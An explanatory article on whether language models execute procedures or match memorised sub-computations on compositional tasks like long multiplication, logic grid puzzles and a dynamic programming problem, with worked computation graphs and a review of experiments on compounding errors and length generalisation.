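# Subgraph matching and compounding errors in step-by-step compositional tasks

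## Compositional tasks, written steps and computation graphs

A compositional task is a problem solved by combining the results of simpler steps, each of which a reader can check separately. Long multiplication, for example, combines single-digit products, carrying and a final addition. Large language models can write out solutions to such problems line by line, much as a pupil would. Researchers disagree about what produces these lines. The model may be executing the procedure, computing each line from the lines above it by the stated operation, with occasional errors. Or it may be joining partial computations that occurred in its training data, which is called subgraph matching. The two would look alike on familiar problems but should give different results on unfamiliar ones.

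The effect of length is also disputed. Later steps build on earlier ones, so a wrong value near the start can make every later value wrong. A model that gets nearly every step right may therefore still get most long problems wrong.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is the usual reference for both ideas. Between January and May 2023, Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the smaller models LLaMA and Flan-T5, on multiplication, a logic puzzle and a dynamic programming problem. All are transformers, the neural network design that most language models use. The models are now several generations old, but the definitions do not depend on which models were tested.

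### How a language model writes out a solution

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Given a prompt and the tokens generated so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next (Vassar lecture slides, 2025). The program that runs the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. Raschka explains in *Autoregressive text generation* that this loop is called "autoregressive" because the output of earlier rounds becomes part of the input to the next.

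A model can use a number it has already written, but it cannot erase it. If the number is wrong, the model can write a correction later, but the wrong number stays in the text on which every later token depends.

Dziri and colleagues drew each token at random according to the model's probabilities, but only from the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.7 (nucleus sampling). A digit with a probability of 0.7 or more is therefore always chosen. A wrong digit can appear only where the right one had a lower probability than that, so the errors in their experiments did not come from unlucky draws where the model had put nearly all its probability on the right digit.

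Researchers can test a model on a task with or without training it further. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the usual definitions. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only an instruction in plain language. In few-shot prompting, the prompt also contains a few solved examples. Neither changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on examples of the task. For compositional tasks, the question at issue is whether a model learns something new from the examples in its prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. The terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot" leave this open, a caution that *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, repeats from the original definitions.

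The examples, whether in the prompt or in the fine-tuning data, can contain a question and its answer, or a question and the full working. The second format is called a scratchpad, a term from *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021). A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it has to give the answer at once, a hard problem gets no more computation than an easy one. *Show Your Work* addresses this limitation without changing the network, by letting the model write intermediate results before the answer. For 29 + 57, the first step in the training text is to add 9 and 7 and record a 6 with a carry of 1. The next is to add 2, 5 and the carry and record an 8 with a carry of 0. The answer, 86, comes after these steps. The model is trained on all of this text, but in the test it gets only the question and has to produce the working itself.

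The gains were partial. On polynomials of degree three or less, a scratchpad raised the accuracy of a model with 137 billion parameters and four examples in its prompt from 8.8% to 20.1%, and that of a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters from 31.8% to 50.7%. The researchers also tested predicting the output of short Python programs written by people. With only 374 programming problems to train on, direct answers were correct more often than those with a scratchpad (10% against 5%). The scratchpad did better on this task only after the researchers added training data.

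Nye and colleagues also hoped that writing steps down would keep small errors from growing. Values inside a network are continuous and can drift a little at every stage. Written digits are discrete, so rounding to a token removes small deviations. But a deviation large enough to change the digit puts a wrong digit in the text for later steps to use.

Gallagher (2024), in a commentary also called *Faith and Fate*, treats the scratchpad as a kind of chain of thought, the general practice of having a model reason in words before it answers. A more recent survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes the two. It describes a scratchpad as a workspace that stores values for later steps to reuse, whereas a chain of thought produces values in sequence without explicitly managing them. Under either definition, nothing in the format checks that each line follows from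 the previous one, so the model can write a line that doesn't.

### Computation graphs

Judging a solution step by step requires the correct value for every step. Dziri and colleagues get these values from a computation graph, a diagram of an algorithm's run on one input. Each value in the run of a deterministic algorithm A on an input x becomes a node. A single primitive, one of A's basic operations, computes each new value from earlier ones, and arrows lead from those earlier values to the new one. The nodes with no incoming arrows, called sources, are the inputs, and the only node with no outgoing arrows holds the final output A(x). No value depends on itself, so the arrows never form a loop, which makes the diagram a directed acyclic graph.

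Dziri and colleagues draw the computation graph for 7 × 49 as an example. Its fourteen nodes fall into layers, and a node's layer number is the length of the longest path to it from an input.

| Layer | Values | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | the digits in the question |
| 1 | 63, 28 | one-digit multiplication: 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3, 6, 8, 2 | last digit and carry of 63; last digit and carry of 28 |
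| 3 | 14 | sum: 6 + 8 |
| 4 | 4, 1 | last digit and carry of 14 |
| 5 | 3 | sum: 2 + 1 |
| 6 | 343 | concatenation of 3, 4 and 3 |

Reasoning depth is the largest layer number in the graph, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Here it is 6. More workers would not shorten this chain, because nobody can add 6 and 8 before knowing 63 and 28.

Reasoning width is meant to capture how many values one has to keep in mind at once. To compute it, find each node's shortest distance to any input, then take the mode of those distances. In the graph for 7 × 49, the most common distance is 2, shared by four nodes (3, 6, 8 and 2). Read literally, the definition gives a width of 2, because the mode is itself a distance. To match the stated purpose, the width should be the number of nodes at that distance, which is 4. The definition is imprecise, and average parallelism is easier to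 trust. It is the number of nodes divided by the reasoning depth, here 14/6, or about 2.3. A high value means that the problem has many steps for its depth.

A scratchpad is this graph put into words. Because text is linear, the steps have to be put in an order. Dziri and colleagues require that every value come after the values it depends on (a topological ordering), because a model that writes from left to right can use only the text that is already there. Several orders usually satisfy this rule. In the example, 7 × 4 could come before or after 7 × 9. The wording can also vary. For multiplication, they tried versions from long-winded to terse and kept the one that performed best, and they acknowledge that a different way of writing out the steps might perform differently.

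A computation graph represents a particular algorithm, not the task or the model. There are several correct ways to multiply two numbers, each with its own graph, so a model that reached 343 by another sound method would not be making a mistake. The graph is a standard for checking written steps and does not show what happens inside the network.

### Long multiplication

The first task is to multiply two numbers of up to five digits each. The primitives, listed in the table, are one-digit multiplication, sum, remainder after division by 10 (which gives the last digit), carrying and concatenation. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying two-digit numbers takes four one-digit products and multiplying five-digit numbers takes twenty-five.

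For 35 × 90 the scratchpad of Dziri and colleagues goes as follows, in condensed form:

1. Start with the ones digit of 90, which is 0. 5 × 0 = 0, so write 0.
2. 3 × 0 = 0, so write 0.
3. The first partial product is A = 0.
4. Move to the tens digit of 90, which is 9. 5 × 9 = 45, so write 5 and carry 4.
5. 3 × 9 + 4 = 31, so write 31.
6. The second partial product is B = 315.
7. Shift B one place to the left and add: 0 × 1 + 315 × 10 = 3150.

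The two partial products do not depend on each other, but the steps within the second have a strict order. Computing 31 requires the 4 carried from 45, computing 315 requires 31, and computing 3150 requires 315.

The last line of the scratchpad adds the partial products in one go, whereas the graph for 7 × 49 breaks the final addition into columns, with a node for each digit and carry. Adding 0 and 3150 this way is trivial, but with a five-digit multiplier the same format would leave five long numbers to add in a single line, without any written carrying. A scratchpad "step" can therefore be much harder than a primitive, and harder in larger problems than in small ones. Even so, a fine-tuning example with full working takes about 250 tokens, compared with about 20 for the question and answer alone.

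### A logic grid puzzle

The second task is a version of Einstein's puzzle. Each of K houses in a row has one occupant, and the occupants differ in M attributes such as name, pet or car. The solver has to use a list of clues to fill in a table with K rows and M columns. Dziri and colleagues build each puzzle by drawing a random solution, generating all the clues that hold in it, and removing superfluous clues at random while making sure that only one solution remains. Most clues place a person in a numbered house, put two attributes in the same house, put one attribute directly to the left of another, or put two attributes in neighbouring houses.

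One of their small puzzles has three houses, occupied by Peter, Eric and Arnold. Each likes a different sport (soccer, tennis or basketball) and drives a different car (a Tesla, a Ford or a Camry). There are six clues: the Ford owner loves tennis; Arnold is in the third house; the Camry is directly to the left of the Ford; Eric owns the Camry; Eric loves basketball; and the tennis fan and the soccer fan are neighbours.

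The clue about Arnold fills a cell on its own, so it comes first. The next step needs two clues together. Tennis and soccer are in adjacent houses in a row of three, so basketball must be at one end. Eric likes basketball and Arnold has the third house, so Eric is in the first and Peter is in the second. The rest follows one clue at a time. Eric's Camry goes in house 1, which puts the Ford in house 2 and leaves the Tesla for house 3. The Ford owner likes tennis, so tennis also goes in house 2, which leaves soccer for Arnold.

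The algorithm behind this solution is greedy. At each step, it fills the empty cell or cells that can be determined from the fewest clues, trying single clues first, then pairs, then larger combinations. Dziri and colleagues call this step the elimination function, and it is the task's only primitive. In the computation graph, the sources are the clues, every intermediate node is a partly filled table, and the output is the full table. Each table builds on the previous one, so the graph is close to a chain, with five eliminations in the example.

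A single elimination takes much more reasoning than a one-digit product. The second elimination above combined two clues with the fact about Arnold, the shape of the row and the rule that no two people share a value. "One step" therefore varies in size between tasks, and a model that fails at a puzzle step may have failed at something that a finer graph would show as four or five steps.

### Choosing non-adjacent numbers

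The third task comes from dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by solving smaller versions of it and storing their results. The task is to choose numbers from a list of whole numbers between −5 and 5 so that their sum is as high as possible, without choosing two that are next to each other. The answer is a list with a 1 for each chosen number and a 2 for each number left out. If several choices tie for the highest sum, the right answer is the one that comes first in dictionary order. Because 1 comes before 2, a tie goes to the choice that takes the earlier number.

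The solution works from the end of the list. Let a_i be the number at position i, and let dp_i be the highest sum available from position i onwards. At position i there are two options. Taking a_i rules out the next number, so the best total is a_i + dp_{i+2}. Leaving a_i out makes the best total dp_{i+1}. If both are negative, it is better to choose nothing and get 0. Hence

dp_i = max(dp_{i+1}, a_i + dp_{i+2}, 0).

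The last two positions have no two successors to refer to and need their own rules: dp_n = max(a_n, 0) and dp_{n−1} = max(a_{n−1}, a_n, 0). For the list [3, 2, 1, 5, 2], the first pass gives these values, starting from the end:

| Position | Number | Calculation | dp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | max(2, 0) | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | max(5, 2, 0) | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | max(5, 1 + 2, 0) | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | max(5, 2 + 5, 0) | 7 |
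| 1 | 3 | max(7, 3 + 5, 0) | 8 |

From front to back, the dp values are 8, 7, 5, 5, 2, so the highest possible sum is 8. A second pass, from front to back, finds which numbers make up that sum. It takes a number if the previous number was not taken and dp_i equals a_i + dp_{i+2} (or just a_i, for the last two positions). The output has a 1 for each number taken and a 2 for each number skipped. Position 1 is taken because 8 = 3 + 5. Position 2 also satisfies the equation, since 7 = 2 + 5, but it is skipped because position 1 was taken. Position 3 is skipped because 5 does not equal 1 + 2. Position 4 is taken because 5 = 5 and position 3 was skipped. Position 5 satisfies the equation but is skipped because position 4 was taken. The output is therefore [1, 2, 2, 1, 2], which selects the 3 and the 5.

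The primitives for this task are equals, and, not, sum, max and an indicator function, which returns one number if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. The work grows in proportion to the length of the list. Dziri and colleagues chose an implementation whose graph has the same shape for every list of a given length, so the graphs for the 11⁵ (161,051) lists of five numbers in the permitted range differ only in the values at their nodes. This makes it easier to check which partial computations occurred in training.

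The scratchpads for this task contain some false arithmetic. A template generates them, using the same sentence form for every number left out: either the sum does not match or the previous number blocks this one. At position 2 of the example, this produces the comparison "7 != 2 + 5" (7 is not equal to 2 + 5). The comparison is false, and the full sentence is true only because its other half is true. The same thing happens at position 5, with "2 != 2". A model with such lines in its prompt or training data is given correct conclusions alongside false arithmetic, which can make it harder to tell later whether the model computes what it writes.

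### The two hypotheses

Dziri and colleagues propose two hypotheses about how transformers handle such tasks. According to the first, a model reduces many-step reasoning to matching, producing steps because similar ones occurred in its training data, not because it has learned the underlying rule. Gallagher points out, for example, that the computation of 7 × 4 is a subgraph of the computation of 7 × 49, and a model may get 28 at that step by recalling it from training. If this hypothesis is right, a model should do well when the parts of a new problem are common in its training data, and badly when they are rare or the problem is more complex.

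The second hypothesis is that mistakes compound, because an early mistake feeds into the steps that use its result, and that models may therefore have an inherent limit on complex problems with unfamiliar patterns. In *Faith and fate*, a later summary for the Allen Institute for AI, Dziri (2023) distinguishes two ways a problem can grow. It can get wider, with more independent applications of the same function, like the partial products in a multiplication. It can also get deeper, with a function applied repeatedly to its own output, as when each dp value is used to compute the next. If a model carries 5 instead of 4 in 35 × 90, every later step can be correct arithmetic (27 + 5 = 32, then 325, then 3250) and the answer will still be 100 too high.

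Either hypothesis could be true without the other. A model could use the right rule at every step, on familiar and unfamiliar numbers alike, but make a mistake in applying it once in a hundred steps. Unless it caught its mistakes, it would fail most problems that take several hundred steps. Such a model would fit the second hypothesis and be a counterexample to the first.

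## Executing a procedure, matching stored pieces and guessing from surface features

A model that makes occasional errors in executing the procedure and a model whose stored pieces do not fit the problem may fail the same long multiplications. Telling them apart requires knowing where each written value came from and what the model would have written if an earlier value had been different.

### Three ways to arrive at a correct step

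A model that executes a procedure computes each step from the values it has already written, on both new and familiar inputs. In 35 × 90, for example, it adds the carried 4 to 27 and writes 31, and it would have written 32 if it had carried 5. Because the definition includes what the model would have done with other values, a single correct solution cannot show that a model meets it.

In subgraph matching, a node's value comes from a partial computation seen in training. Dziri and colleagues formalize this using the full computation of a node, which is the node together with every earlier node it depends on. In the graph for 7 × 49, the full computation of 28 has three nodes: 7, 4 and 28. The full computation of 14 has eight: 7, 4, 9, 63, 28, 6, 8 and 14. The smaller piece is an entry in the times table. A model that has stored the larger one can write 14 without doing any of the three layers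 of work that lead to it.

Guessing from surface features means skipping the intermediate steps and using a surface pattern, a statistical link between part of the input and part of the answer. For example, the product of 35 and 90 must end in 0 because 5 × 0 = 0, so predicting the last digit doesn't require the partial products. Such patterns rarely give a whole answer, because the middle digits of a long product depend on nearly all the digits of both factors. They explain partly correct answers better than fully correct ones.

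Pattern matching can answer some questions that a learner has never seen. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines it through fragments of the input that are interchangeable. Suppose a learner has seen that (2 + 6) × 4 and (3 + 5) × 4 both equal 32, which is some evidence that "2 + 6" and "3 + 5" are interchangeable. If it has also seen that (2 + 6) × 7 = 56, it can answer (3 + 5) × 7 without having seen that question or knowing how to add. Formally, two fragments are functionally equivalent if they gave the same result in at least k shared contexts and never gave different ones. The coverage of the training data is the set of inputs that a chain of such swaps can reach from a training example, and pattern matching in this sense works only on those inputs.

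To test the idea, Chang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on two-step tasks. The operations were random lookup tables over 50 symbols, so no arithmetic rule could help. On new combinations of familiar steps, the models learned faster when the training data contained more shared contexts, and one shared context was not enough in practice. When a question needed a table entry missing from the training data, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long the training lasted. No solver could have done much better, because the missing entries were random. The experiment therefore shows where matching stops working, but not whether a model would get further on a task that has a rule to learn.

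Chang and colleagues suggest two mechanisms that could let a learner generalise beyond the coverage. A learner can use a general property of an operation, such as the fact that the order of factors doesn't matter in multiplication. It can also reuse one operation at different positions, which they call shared-operator generalisation. Long multiplication depends on this reuse, because the same times table applies to the ones digit and the ten-thousands digit. Of the mechanisms they discuss, shared-operator generalisation is the closest to executing a procedure.

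Deciding which inputs are new is also harder than it looks. "Add 3, then add 5" and "add 5, then add 3" are different sequences of steps, but they give the same result for every number, so a model trained on one may succeed on the other without having combined anything. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a combination of steps counts as new only if no combination in the training data maps inputs to outputs in the same way.

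### Four imagined solvers

The first is a pupil who knows the one-digit times table by heart and has learned the rules for carrying, shifting and adding. She can multiply by any ordinary standard, but she recalls every one-digit product rather than working it out. By the definition above, each of these products is a match with a one-step piece. Execution is therefore compatible with memorising single steps and to some degree requires it, because every procedure ends in operations that the solver already knows. The pupil needs only 81 facts, from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9, and a rule for zero to multiply numbers of any length, because the next step uses each product.

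A student may have practised 7 × 8 less than 2 × 3 and get it wrong more often. Her accuracy would then vary with how often she had practised each product, even though she follows the procedure throughout.

Another solver has also memorised all 810 products of a two-digit and a one-digit number. In 35 × 90, he writes 315 without carrying. If he also knows the rules for combining products, he can split 4735 × 6 into 47 × 6 and 35 × 6, shift the first result two places, and add 28,200 and 210 to get 28,410. He is also executing a procedure, but with larger primitives. If he knows the 810 products but not the rules, he can solve every two-digit by one-digit problem but not 135 × 9. With or without the rules, he would give the same answers on any test limited to the 810 products.

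Memorising every answer soon becomes impractical as the numbers get longer. Dziri and colleagues count 81,000 problems that multiply a three-digit number by a two-digit one, 81 million that are four digits by four, and 8.1 billion that are five by five. Each extra digit multiplies the count by ten, while the pupil's list stays at 81 entries. Execution therefore differs from matching in the size of the memorised unit and in whether the result of one unit is used in the next. Using large units is not a defect in itself. Dziri remarks in her summary for the Allen Institute that people use shortcuts too, but they can tell when a shortcut applies, an ability she thinks language models lack.

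The answer-first solver reaches the result before writing anything, then adds working to go with it. In a language model, this means that the network's internal computation determines the answer before the working appears in the text. The working may be flawless, but it plays no part in producing the answer.

The last solver follows the procedure faithfully but makes a mistake on 1% of steps. If her mistakes are independent and she never corrects them, her probability of completing n steps without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, which is 78% for 25 steps, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300.

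The table shows what to expect from each solver. The last column shows what to expect when a researcher changes a number in the working and lets the solver continue from there.

| Solver | Accuracy on larger problems | Dependence on training frequency | Step errors | Effect of altering a written step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil with the times table and the rules | stays high | only for single products | few; a badly learned product goes wrong wherever it occurs | later values change to match |
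| 810 products, with the rules | stays high | only for the stored products | few; no written steps inside a stored product | later values change, unless the altered step lies inside a stored product |
| 810 products, without the rules | collapses beyond two digits by one | strong, for whole problems | local errors wherever no stored piece fits | little or none |
| Answer first, working afterwards | depends on the source of the answer, not on the length of the working | strong if the answer comes from memory | possibly none; otherwise wrong steps beside a right answer | none on the answer |
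| Executor with 1% slips | falls smoothly with the number of steps | none | scattered local errors, each followed by propagation errors | later values change to match |

Frequency is informative only for pieces that span several steps, because every solver with a times table recalls single products from memory. If the answer-first solver writes flawless working, only the last column distinguishes him from a solver who executes the procedure.

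The way accuracy falls as problems grow is more informative than accuracy on large problems alone. If a model executes a procedure with a constant error rate per step, its accuracy on short problems predicts its accuracy on long ones. Dziri reports that GPT-4 got 92% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right when its prompt contained worked examples. Such a problem takes nine one-digit products, while a five-digit by five-digit problem takes twenty-five. If each one-digit product carried the same independent risk of error, accuracy on the larger problem would be 0.92 to the power of 25/9, or about 79%, but accuracy on the most complex problems stayed near zero.

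GPT-4's accuracy fell more steeply than 0.99ⁿ, so it was not executing the procedure with a constant error rate. It may still have been executing the procedure if the steps became harder, especially the final addition, which the scratchpad puts in a single line. Errors can also become more frequent as the text grows. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes experiments that gave models the plan and all the necessary knowledge, leaving only execution. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps rose, partly because models made more mistakes when the text already contained their own earlier ones. Letting a model think before it answered reduced this effect.

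### Why compounding needs execution, or something close to it

An early mistake can spoil a later step only if the later step uses it. The answer-first solver can write a wrong carry in 35 × 90 and still finish with 3150, because he doesn't use the carry to get the answer. The slipping executor does use it, so the same mistake makes his answer wrong. A propagation error, in which a model computes a step correctly from a wrong earlier value, is therefore some evidence that the model took that value from its own text and used it.

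A model that executes a procedure but makes occasional errors also loses accuracy on longer problems, so falling accuracy does not by itself show that a model is not executing a procedure. The exponential bounds that Dziri and colleagues derive do not separate the two cases either. As they point out, the bounds apply to any high-performing estimator of the steps, whatever method it uses.

The reverse inference is also unsafe, because a solver can match pieces one at a time and pass its mistakes on. Suppose it looks up 7 × 9 while computing 7 × 49 and retrieves 54 instead of 63. It then carries 5 instead of 6 and ends with 334 instead of 343, even though every later lookup is correct. Both hypotheses are true of this solver, because it produces its steps by matching and its early mistake compounds. But with pieces this small and a complete set of them, it hardly differs from the pupil with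 her times table. If "matching" includes this case, the first hypothesis can be true of a model without being a criticism of it.

The criticism is serious when the stored pieces are large, but the two hypotheses then begin to conflict. A solver who retrieves 343 in one step has no intermediate carry to get wrong. When a single match covers more of the graph, fewer results pass from one piece to the next, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. Explaining a model's failures by compounding errors requires assuming that it did most of the steps separately, while explaining its successes by large stored pieces requires the opposite assumption.

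The hypotheses also predict different behavior after a mistake. After a wrong carry of 5 in 35 × 90, a solver executing the procedure writes 32. A solver that has stored 35 × 9 = 315 as one piece may still write 31, which is the correct value but does not follow from the line before it (a restoration error). A solver that depends on long stretches of remembered working may well make further local errors, because correct worked examples contain no wrong carries and the text after its first mistake is therefore unlike any it has stored. Mistakes due to missing pieces should also recur on the same rare combinations, whereas random slips should be scattered.

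### Signs of several processes in one model

A real model may resemble more than one of the solvers. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, looked for signs of different processes in GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, all now old models. The models had to decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, for example, "FDW" stands for "CAT". The researchers prompted the models to write one letter per line, then the whole word.

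This task separates difficulty from familiarity. Larger shifts take more counting, up to 13, after which it is quicker to count in the other direction. A shift of 13 is also by far the most common one on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. A noisy executor should therefore do worst at 13, while a solver that relies on memory should do best there. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, which is consistent with noisy execution, but it spiked at 13, which suggests memory also played a part.

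The written letters and the final word often disagreed. When the right answer was a common word, GPT-4 made a mistake in the letters but still gave the correct word in 34 of 100 cases with a shift of 4, and in 55 of 100 with a shift of 13. When the right answer was a nonsense string, this happened in only 1 case with a shift of 4 and 19 with a shift of 13. GPT-4 seems to have favoured likely words even when the letters it had just written spelled something else. Yet when Prabhakar and colleagues told it to follow the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, accuracy dropped to about the level it had without any working. GPT-4 therefore did depend on the letters it wrote, even though its final word sometimes contradicted them.

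GPT-4 was also almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters. It could therefore do the necessary arithmetic, but its average accuracy on the letter version was only 32%. Failure on one form of a task is thus weak evidence that a model lacks the rule. The results fit a model that executes the procedure with some errors and sometimes answers from memory or based on which words are likely.

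### How commentators have read the claim

Dziri and colleagues found that propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors. They concluded that the models could do single steps, perhaps from memory, but failed to plan and to combine them. A sceptic could reply that a propagation error is a step the model did connect to an earlier one, and that the error categories don't measure wrong plans or failures to combine results. On this reading, GPT-4 had a workable plan and would have scored well without its many local errors. The sceptic still has to explain why there were so many, since an educated adult with pencil and paper also makes mistakes in long multiplications but gets some of them right.

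Gallagher is more sympathetic to the original claim and calls transformers "fuzzy pattern matchers". On this view, a model works like a search engine, retrieving examples that roughly resemble part of the problem and combining them. To an observer, the result can be indistinguishable from reasoning. *Faith and Fate* uses a stricter standard, counting a piece as seen only if exactly the same computation occurred in training. Rough resemblance can explain more behaviour, but it is difficult to test unless one says in advance which resemblances count. For example, 7 × 48 looks very much like 7 × 49, but its answer, 336, is wrong for 7 × 49.

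Gallagher recognizes this weakness, asks what kind of approximate matching is meant, and admits to using "systematic" and "algorithmic" without defining them, as much of the literature does. Gallagher also mentions later work by McLeish and colleagues, where a better way of representing each digit's position let models add much longer numbers than those in their training data but improved multiplication less. If subgraph matching were a general limit of transformers, it would be odd for a fix so specific to addition to overcome it.

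*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) goes further, arguing that models complete memorised patterns both when they explain an algorithm and when they try to carry it out, and that the two sets of patterns are different. This would explain why a model can describe long multiplication perfectly and then get it wrong. In support, the paper incorrectly claims that multiplication lies outside TC⁰, the class of problems that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve in one pass. Multiplying two whole numbers is a standard example of a problem inside TC⁰, and Dziri and colleagues note that transformers can in principle express all three of their tasks. Complexity theory doesn't settle whether training leads a model to such a solution.

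## Accuracy on problems larger than those trained on

A pupil who knows the times table and the rules for combining products can multiply numbers of any length. Much of the case for subgraph matching depends on judging language models by the same standard. A model that had learned the procedure would solve problems larger than those in its training data. Models trained on small problems fail on larger ones, so by this argument they have not learned the procedure.

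Dziri and colleagues devoted most of their experiments to the second premise, which holds for the models of 2023. The first premise is weaker than it looks, because a model could have the right rule and still fail on long numbers if its tokens don't represent digits individually, or if it cannot locate the right digit in a longer text. It could also fail if larger problems require lines that were absent from its training examples, or if random sampling picks wrong digits where the probabilities are close.

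### The experiments of 2023

Without solved examples or fine-tuning, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59%. With 500 test problems per task, the four-point difference could easily be due to chance. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. Solved examples that didn't show the steps barely helped with multiplication and dynamic programming, and did not help with the puzzles. Examples that showed the steps helped more, raising GPT-4's accuracy on three-digit multiplication to the 92% mentioned earlier, but accuracy still dropped to zero as the problems grew.

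Nobody outside OpenAI knew which multiplications were in these models' training data, so researchers could only guess which problems were larger than those trained on. Dziri and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-3 separately for each task on problems of known sizes, once with questions and answers alone and once with full scratchpads.

| Task | Question-answer pairs | Largest problems, answers only | Largest problems, with scratchpads |
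|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | about 1.8 million | 3 × 3 and 4 × 2 digits | 3 × 2 digits |
| Non-adjacent numbers | about 142,000 | lists of 5 | lists of 5 |
| Logic puzzle | about 41,000 | 4 houses, 4 attributes | 4 houses, 4 attributes |

The fine-tuned models were almost perfect on new problems of the trained sizes, but their accuracy collapsed on larger ones, such as lists of six to ten numbers. Scratchpads, which spelled out the working, did not prevent this. Accuracy also collapsed when "larger" meant a deeper or wider computation graph instead of more digits.

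The appendix of *Faith and Fate* swaps two of these counts, giving 142,000 puzzles and 41,000 lists. The main text must be right, because there are 11 + 11² + 11³ + 11⁴ + 11⁵ = 177,155 lists of one to five integers from −5 to 5. The researchers set aside 10% for validation and 10% for testing, which leaves 141,724. The multiplication figure of 1.8 million seems to be the count before setting anything aside, since the sizes used in training contain 1,799,091 problems in all.

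High accuracy on the trained sizes is weak evidence of whether a model is matching subgraphs or executing the procedure, because the training data included such a large share of the possible problems at those sizes. For any list of five numbers, 50 other lists differ from it in exactly one position, and on average about 40 of these were in the training data.

Some networks begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data. This is called grokking. To look for it, Dziri and colleagues kept fine-tuning GPT-3 on multiplication far beyond the point where accuracy on the problem sizes seen in training had levelled off. They ran 420,000 steps without scratchpads (60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000) and 30,000 steps with them (40 passes, $40,000). Accuracy on larger problems did not improve. They say even longer training might have worked, but consider it too inefficient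 to be a solution. Adding larger problems to the training data was too expensive. Four passes over every product of up to five by five digits, about 9.1 billion examples, would have cost about $12 million even without scratchpads.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that this kind of training does not produce systematic problem solving. They attributed the failure partly to the fact that transformers generate one token at a time, without an overall view of the task.

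### What else could make accuracy collapse

GPT-3's tokenizer splits long numbers into chunks of several digits, while the multiplication method taught in school works on single digits. To test whether this was the obstacle, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, from scratch on about 90 million multiplication problems of up to four by four digits, with one token per digit. It still failed on three-digit by three-digit problems, even though its training data included problems of that size (less than 1% of the total). Because the model never learned these small cases, its failure doesn't show how a model that had mastered small problems with single-digit tokens would do on larger ones.

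Newer results also suggest that tokenization is not the main obstacle. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) required small open models to answer multiplication problems immediately. Two of the models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, read numbers one digit at a time but got only 26.5% and 2.6% of three-digit by three-digit products right.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave larger models the same problems in digits and in number words, which produce entirely different tokens. They measured difficulty by arithmetic load, the total number of digits in both factors times the number of non-zero digits, so 47 × 36 has a load of 4 × 4 = 16. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 50% at a load of 68.6 in digits and 67.9 in words. For GPT-4o the two loads were 53.0 and 52.9, and for Grok 4.20 they were 69.9 and 65.3. The way the question was split into tokens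 made little difference, though a model may convert the words into digits before it calculates.

Position is a more serious concern. A transformer uses a position encoding to mark where each token stands in the text. GPT-3's general training included long texts, so the positions were not new to it, but fine-tuning on lists of up to five numbers never required it to pick out the sixth. In the dynamic programming task, GPT-3 often wrote a list of the wrong length, usually too short, even after fine-tuning. Such an answer is wrong however well the model chooses numbers, and it suggests that the model lost track of length. Wei, whose own experiment is described below, credits two methods with letting models handle lengths two or three times those in the training data: position coupling, which gives related digits matching position labels, and priming, which adds a few longer examples to the training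 data. That gain would be hard to explain if the models had only stored pieces, though it falls far short of "any length".

The training format may matter even more. If the second factor is always the shorter one, the scratchpads for products of up to three by two digits need only two partial products, A and B. A three-digit second factor requires a third partial product, C, shifted two places, and a final sum of three terms, so no fine-tuning example would have contained such lines. A pupil would infer them from the pattern, and it is fair to expect the same of a model that has learned the method. But overall accuracy doesn't distinguish a failure to infer a new kind of line from a failure to compute the lines already taught.

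A model can get every other step right and still fail at the final sum, which these scratchpads put in a single line. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer transformer with about 10.6 million parameters that scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, even though it carried out most of the procedure. For 983 × 43, it split the factors into 900 + 80 + 3 and 40 + 3 and correctly worked out products such as 900 × 40 = 36,000. It could add two numbers almost perfectly, but most of its errors came in the last line, where the format required it to add as many as nine at once.

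Some networks do extend what they learn to much larger problems when the format suits the task. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports results for recurrent networks rather than transformers. These networks update an internal state of fixed size as they read a text, and they had an external memory that they could read by moving pointers. After training on additions of up to five digits, they added thousand-digit numbers without error. They also learned to multiply by one- and two-digit factors and stayed accurate on numbers orders of magnitude longer than those in training. This is only part of the task that GPT-3 failed, because the second factor never had more than two digits and so the number of partial products did not grow. Still, these networks also write one token at a time, so writing in sequence cannot by itself explain the collapse in accuracy.

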